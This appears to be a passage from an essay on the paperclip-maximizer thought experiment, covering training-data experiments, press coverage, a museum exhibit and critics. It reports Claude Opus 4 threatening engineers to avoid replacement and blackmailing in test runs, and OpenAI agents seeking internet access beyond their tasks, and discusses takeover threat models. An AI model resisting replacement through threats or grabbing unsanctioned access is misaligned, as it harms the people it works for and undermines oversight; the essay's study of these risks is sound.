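| Documents about bad AI added | 51% | 40% |
| Documents about good AI added | 9% | 6% |

The text the models were trained on clearly affected their choices. Extra documents about good AI had a large effect that carried over to new scenarios, while the effect of those about bad AI was small and disappeared in new scenarios. After all four models had gone through the same assistant training, the one given extra documents about bad AI made fewer bad choices than the one trained on ordinary text. The model given documents about good AI kept its advantage. When instructed to be helpful, harmless and honest, it chose badly 9% of the time, compared with 34% for the model trained on ordinary text.

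The questions were multiple-choice, so they show which option a model picks, not what it would do with real tools and time to plan. The filter removed factual writing as well as fiction, and the team didn't test paperclip stories separately. None of the models made anything like HQU's wager. The experiment supports the part of Gwern's plot where an AI's reading shapes its idea of how AIs behave, but it doesn't test the part where the AI calculates that a takeover would benefit it.

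Tice and colleagues also tried something close to the LessWrong proposal for friendly stories by adding fiction with admirable AI characters, including a version of *Huckleberry Finn* with a loyal AI companion. This worked much less well than adding documents about the specific dilemmas in the test. They suggested that too much of the stories' text was plot and scenery, or that such small models couldn't apply a lesson from a gentle story to a high-stakes decision.

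Later training can also undo what a model picks up from documents. Baines, Bostock and colleagues (2026), in *Stress-testing Alignment Midtraining*, taught models of up to 110 billion parameters about a fictional shipping business, using documents in which dispatchers follow a charter of rules. They then trained the models on examples in which following the charter and maximizing profit led to the same choice. When the two conflicted, the largest model followed the charter 90% of the time. That figure fell to 13% when the team repeated the training with 2% of the examples changed to favour profit, although the model still endorsed the charter in conversation. Documents that promoted profit also lost much of their influence when 2% of the examples favoured the charter. Later training may undo bad lessons from fiction just as easily, though the team didn't test that.

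Anthropic has made the strongest claim about a commercial model. In tests before its release in 2025, Claude Opus 4 sometimes threatened engineers when told that they might replace it. Euronews (2026) reported that the company now blames "internet text that portrays AI as evil and interested in self-preservation". *Better Bedtime Stories for AI* (Finn, 2026) quotes the company's explanation that Claude took an unfamiliar scenario for the opening of a dramatic story and behaved as its early training led it to expect an AI would. In that account, Claude was role-playing as HQU does in Gwern's story, but without HQU's wager.

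According to Slashdot's *Anthropic Says 'Evil' Portrayals of AI Were Responsible For Claude's Blackmail Attempts*, earlier models blackmailed people in up to 96% of test runs, while models since Claude Haiku 4.5 have never done so. Anthropic credits part of the improvement to documents about Claude's constitution (its written statement of values) and to stories about AIs behaving admirably. The success of these stories suggests that fiction can help a large commercial model more than it helped the small ones. It doesn't prove that stories about evil AIs caused the blackmail, since good examples could correct a habit whatever its origin.

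## Paperclips in the press, a prank and a museum, and what the public learned

Newspaper articles usually give the thought experiment a sentence or two, compared with the hours it takes to finish *Universal Paperclips*, so journalists have to leave out most of the argument. The accuracy of the short version depends mainly on how the journalist explains where the AI got its goal and why a goal of making paperclips would lead it to seek power or kill people.

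### The argument in a sentence or two

Chen's 2014 article about Bostrom for the Chronicle of Higher Education opens with a world that ends because a superintelligence "just wants more paper clips". Nobody in this opening orders the paperclips. Chen reported that Bostrom created the example to show that we are wrong to imagine such machines as "particularly clever math nerds".

An interview with Bostrom on the website of the Oxford Martin School, which housed his research institute, uses the version from his book, with an AI in a paperclip factory. It also explains how the AI's goal could lead to power, since its intelligence would let it acquire resources, which it would use to increase its own capabilities. Bostrom says that "when dumb, smarter is safer; when smart, smarter is more dangerous." A clumsy machine has fewer accidents as it gets smarter, but beyond some point more intelligence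 helps it get around the people in charge of it.

That step is almost absent from *AI Is an Existential Threat—Just Not the Way You Think*, which Scientific American reprinted from The Conversation in the summer of 2023. The philosopher Nir Eisikovits describes an AI told to make as many paperclips as possible, which might destroy factories and cause car accidents to find raw materials. The AI doesn't improve itself or resist being switched off. In another version, an AI asked to get a table at a popular restaurant shuts down phone networks and traffic lights so that nobody else can get there. This example explains the logic better than the paperclips do, because the reader can see why other people are in the way.

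Eisikovits called both scenarios science fiction. He wrote that AI could not plan the "goals and subordinate goals" they require and had too little access to critical infrastructure to do such damage. That reasonably described the chatbots of 2023, but the claim about planning is out of date. The agents in OpenAI's test of impossible tasks worked out for themselves that better internet access would be useful and tried to get it.

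The Associated Press gave the paperclip maximizer only a clause in its September 2026 guide to doomsday scenarios, which ABC News ran as *A look at AI doomsday scenarios* (2026). The guide begins with AI designing an unstoppable disease, starting a nuclear war or turning the whole Earth into "paper clip factories, as one thought experiment goes". The factories come from Bostrom's 2003 paper. The clause leaves out the order the AI was given and its reason for building the factories, so it does little more than remind readers who already know the story. In the article's accounts of nuclear war and engineered germs, the main danger is people using AI to attack other people. The reporters then explain that misalignment would not arise from malice, which is the lesson of the paperclip story, though they don't mention paperclips there.

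Two websites published whole articles about the example on 12 September 2026. IFLScience's *How A Super-Intelligent AI Designed To Make Paperclips* (2026) attributes the goal to the AI's design in its headline, and explains in the line below that an AI needn't be evil to destroy us, since some "might just want to make office equipment". On the Greek site Techmaniacs, Amprazis (2026) also describes people giving the AI its goal in *Μια υπερ-έξυπνη AI που θέλει απλώς να φτιάχνει συνδετήρες* ("A super-smart AI that just wants to make paperclips"). His summary includes both of the usual reasons the AI would kill humans, which are that they may be an obstacle or a raw material.

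Short retellings usually keep the idea that the AI means no harm, because it takes only a few words. Explaining how the goal leads the AI to seek power takes at least one more sentence, and that explanation is often cut first. Most of the later articles use the popular version, in which people choose the goal. But a handful of articles can't show a trend, and the reference site Know Your Meme, which also has people designing the AI to make paperclips, attributes the disaster to instrumental convergence by name.

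A journalist can also explain instrumental convergence without paperclips. *'Godfather of AI' explains how humanity could end* (Ma, 2026) quotes Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks who had just briefed US senators. Hinton said that AI "may derive subgoals that cause it to want to get rid of people", even without a bad actor. His explanation is less memorable than a planet of paperclips, but a listener can't dismiss it by saying that nobody would ask for that many paperclips.

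The Australian computer scientist Toby Walsh prefers the Greek myth of King Midas. In *AI's 'King Midas' problem*, an extract from his book *God AI*, Walsh (2026) considers a badly thought-out prompt that leads a powerful AI to disaster. Midas wished that everything he touched would turn to gold, and then found that he couldn't eat. His wish is easier to believe than an order for endless paperclips, because people do want gold. But the myth is entirely about asking for the wrong thing, so it doesn't cover an AI whose makers asked for something sensible and got something else. Midas's gift also doesn't gather resources or defend itself.

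### A delivery to OpenAI and a sculpture in San Francisco

In 2022 an employee of Anthropic, which former OpenAI staff had founded the year before, sent OpenAI thousands of paperclips shaped like the OpenAI logo. The Wall Street Journal reported the prank in November 2023. The joke depends on knowing the thought experiment, as OpenAI's staff could be expected to. The sender presumably meant that OpenAI was building the machine that would ruin the world to make something worthless, represented here by the company's own logo. The same accusation could be made against Anthropic, which builds the same kind of AI.

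The Misalignment Museum, a temporary exhibition that opened in San Francisco in early 2023, had to reach people who had never heard of the paperclip maximizer. It displayed *Paperclip Embrace*, a sculpture of two people hugging, which Hillary Clark and another artist made from about 15,000 paperclips. The local news site Mission Local explained the reference more fully than most national coverage. In its account, programmers order an AI to make paperclips, and the site gives both reasons why the AI would kill everyone.

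In the museum's story, an AI seizes most of the world to get more computing power and kills almost everybody, then realises it was wrong and builds the museum as a memorial. A caption visible from the street read "Sorry for killing most of humanity". A paperclip maximizer would never be sorry, because nothing in its goal could make the killing a mistake. The apology is funny and probably attracted visitors, but it also suggests that a clever enough AI eventually adopts human values, which we can't count on if the orthogonality thesis is right.

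Mission Local made a similar slip when it described a misaligned AI as one with an underdeveloped "knowledge and acceptance of ethics", since the AI in the thought experiment lacks only the acceptance.

Audrey Kim, the museum's director, had become interested in AI safety while working on self-driving cars. She thought it "highly unlikely that AI will extract my atoms to turn me into paper clips", but she thought the technology could cause other kinds of destruction, and she used the example to argue for caution and planning. She hoped something tangible would help people understand. The hundred tickets for the opening sold out within two days, and a venture capital firm committed $250,000.

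Visitors drew different conclusions. One technology worker was excited about AI and said, "Ask me in five years." Another half-joked that our species is only an incubator for the next intelligence. A third, who had a master's degree in computer engineering, thought worrying was reasonable but hard to do because the danger seemed very far away. Readers who commented on the article wrote about automated phone lines, losing their jobs to AI, and whether Genghis Khan ever fought in Ukraine.

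### Whose fears are these?

The American writer Erik J. Larson argues in *Will AI really turn us into paperclips?* (Engelsberg Ideas, 2026) that thought experiments like the paperclip maximizer reveal more about our intuitions and fears than about AI. He places it in a long tradition of thought experiments. In 1714 the philosopher Gottfried Wilhelm Leibniz imagined a thinking machine enlarged to the size of a mill. A visitor who walked inside would find parts pushing other parts, but nothing that explained a perception. Larson also recalls the apple that led Newton to ask whether the force pulling it down also held the Moon in its path.

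Newton's question led to calculations that people could compare with the Moon's actual motion. Leibniz's mill has no such test, and it persuades only readers who share his sense that perception could not be found among the parts. The paperclip maximizer is partly like each. Whether a brilliant mind could care only about paperclips is hard to settle except by argument until somebody builds one. But researchers can observe whether AI agents with different tasks seek the same resources, and they have begun to do so. Larson's charge applies better to the first question.

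Cashmore (2026), in *AI Can Destroy Humanity. But Why Would It?*, holds that we imagine AI rising against us because we attribute human emotions and drives to it. Bostrom would agree that this is an error, and he told Chen he wanted to correct it. His reasons for expecting the AI to resist being switched off don't depend on it having emotions. To answer him, a critic has to show why a machine that plans well would not act on those reasons.

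The programmer Maciej Cegłowski opened his 2016 talk *Superintelligence*, published on Idle Words, with the physicists who asked in 1945 whether an atomic bomb might set fire to the atmosphere. They could calculate the answer because they understood the nuclear reactions involved. Cegłowski accepted that the possibility of a runaway machine intelligence deserved a serious answer too, but one of his objections was that complex minds probably have complex motivations. He suggested that a real paperclip maximizer might spend its time writing poems about paperclips or arguing about them on Reddit.

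This objection is stronger than it sounds, because humans, the only highly intelligent minds we know, do have many competing interests. But evolution gave us those interests, while an AI's goals depend on how people train it. The next group of critics starts with that training.

### Language models and the million paperclips

The legal scholar Peter Salib and a co-author argue in AI Frontiers' *Today's AIs Aren't Paperclip Maximizers. That Doesn't Mean They're Not Risky* (2025) that the classic case for thinking disaster is likely needs more than the orthogonality thesis. People who make this case also tend to assume that an AI's goal is like a random draw from all possible goals, few of which leave room for humanity.

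Language models learn by imitating human text, so one would expect their goals to be roughly human rather than random, and in conversation they mostly seem to be. They also became good at reasoning without becoming obsessive. Salib and his co-author illustrate that kind of obsession with a variant in which the AI has to make exactly one million paperclips. After making them, it can't be completely sure that it counted correctly, so it ends up turning the solar system into equipment for counting them.

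The variant shows why limiting the goal doesn't make a maximizer safe. Suppose the AI is 99% sure after its first count, and each recount removes nine-tenths of the remaining doubt. It reaches 99.9%, then 99.99%, but never 100%. If it values only being right about the count, another recount is always worth more to it than anything else it could do with the planet. A person would stop after the second count because they have other things to do. AI Frontiers says it is hard to imagine a language model behaving less sensibly than that person.

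The essay adds two doubts about instrumental convergence. The philosopher J. Dmitri Gallow examined Bostrom's claims in 2024 and found "grains of truth" in them, but not enough to make catastrophe the default outcome. Salib has argued that a rational AI might decline to build a more powerful successor because it could not be sure the successor would share its goals. Players of *Universal Paperclips* face this problem when their probes drift. Yet people are building more powerful AI now without knowing how to guarantee its goals, so the risk doesn't ensure that anyone will hold back.

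Salib and his co-author then qualify their argument. Newer reasoning models begin by imitating people, but a second stage of training rewards them for solving problems whose answers a computer can check. AlphaZero, a program that mastered board games, learned in a similar way and found strategies that seemed alien to human players. More of this training could push language models back towards the behaviour the older arguments predicted.

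The essay appeared in May 2025, and the behaviour of OpenAI's agents has since given some support to that warning. The objection succeeds against the literal paperclip maximizer, which has one fixed goal, but an AI could still adopt subgoals that are useful for its task and that people don't want.

### Companies as maximizers

Other writers cast companies or people, rather than an AI, as the maximizer. In a 2017 talk, the British science fiction writer Charlie Stross described corporations as "slow AI". He argued that every company, whatever it sells, also has to bring in revenue, which is its equivalent of paperclips. The American technology writer Nicholas Carr applies the image to the AI industry. *Is AI the Paperclip?* (Nielsen, 2026) relays his suggestion that the story works better as a fable than as a thought experiment. "It's about people making AIs," Carr wrote, and he asked whether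 we are not already harvesting the world's resources in a single-minded effort to improve AIs.

In 2003, Bostrom had denied that companies are superintelligences. A company can do things that no individual can, but he thought it too loosely integrated to count as one intellect, and worse than a single person at many tasks. The AI industry illustrates this loose integration, because people in it can object to what their companies are doing, whereas no part of a paperclip maximizer would object to making paperclips. According to ABC News, several executives have endorsed slowing development for safety reasons, and a researcher named Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic because he thought that it and its competitors were acting irresponsibly.

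The comparison with companies explains how a group of decent people can pursue a target that few of them would defend. The original story can't explain this because its AI acts alone. But the comparison leaves out how much more capable the AI is. Governments can fine a company, break it up or close it, whereas Bostrom's AI is dangerous because nobody can do any of these things to it.

In AI Frontiers, Salib and his co-author propose that sufficiently capable AIs should be able to make contracts, own property and bring certain lawsuits, as companies already can. They hope this would give AIs a reason to cooperate with people. It might work for AIs with roughly human goals and limited power, but a paperclip maximizer would honour its contracts only while it needed its partners, as the Clippy account did with the saucepans.

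### Concern and understanding

Many people now worry about the danger the paperclip maximizer was meant to illustrate. Our World in Data reported in November 2026 that 73% of Americans in a Quinnipiac University poll that September were somewhat or very concerned that future AI could threaten human survival. The poll doesn't show why. People had plenty of other reasons for concern that month, including news of OpenAI's rogue agents and the executives' calls to slow down. Some may also have been expecting an evil robot, rather than an AI without malice like the paperclip maximizer.

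Experiments are better at separating causes. Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, ran three online experiments with 10,800 participants in total. They showed people news headlines about AI as a catastrophic risk, its present harms or its benefits, and asked what worried them. Headlines about catastrophe made people more concerned about catastrophe without making them less concerned about present harms, which worried participants much more throughout. This counts against Eisikovits's claim that far-fetched fears about AI obscure its subtler harms, though showing people a few headlines is a limited test of it.

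Hoes and Gilardi measured worry, but a reader can become more worried without learning why an AI might kill anyone. To find out what people learn from the paperclip story, researchers would need to give it to some people, the King Midas story or Hinton's plain sentence to others, and nothing to another group. They could then ask everyone why the AI resists being switched off, whether it hates people and whether more careful instructions would have prevented the disaster. Someone who had understood only the popular version would probably answer yes to the last question.

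Written reactions show some of the ways readers can miss or reject the lesson. RealClearBooks' *Against Safetyism* (2023) lists the paperclip maximizer among scenarios that rest on questionable assumptions, including that a superintelligent AI "will invariably turn evil", though the paperclip maximizer doesn't need to be evil. Martin Tornberg, commenting on Oxford University Press's blog, called the example nonsensical because maximizing paperclips is "not even a remotely intelligent goal". He expected a superintelligent being to recognise the beauty in all living things. Tornberg understood the story but rejected the orthogonality thesis, which readers of a short retelling have to take on trust.

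People who accept the argument also have trouble explaining it to others. Coxon wrote in September 2026 that he needed to work on explaining how exactly AI would end humanity, and that it was "very difficult to convey specific scenarios". A specific scenario is easier to picture, but the listener may find it absurd. In the same ABC News article, the security researcher Juan Andrés Guerrero-Saade, who sits on an OpenAI advisory council on risk, dismissed the doomsday arguments as "sci-fi" that appeals to a childish style of thinking and helps AI companies recruit.
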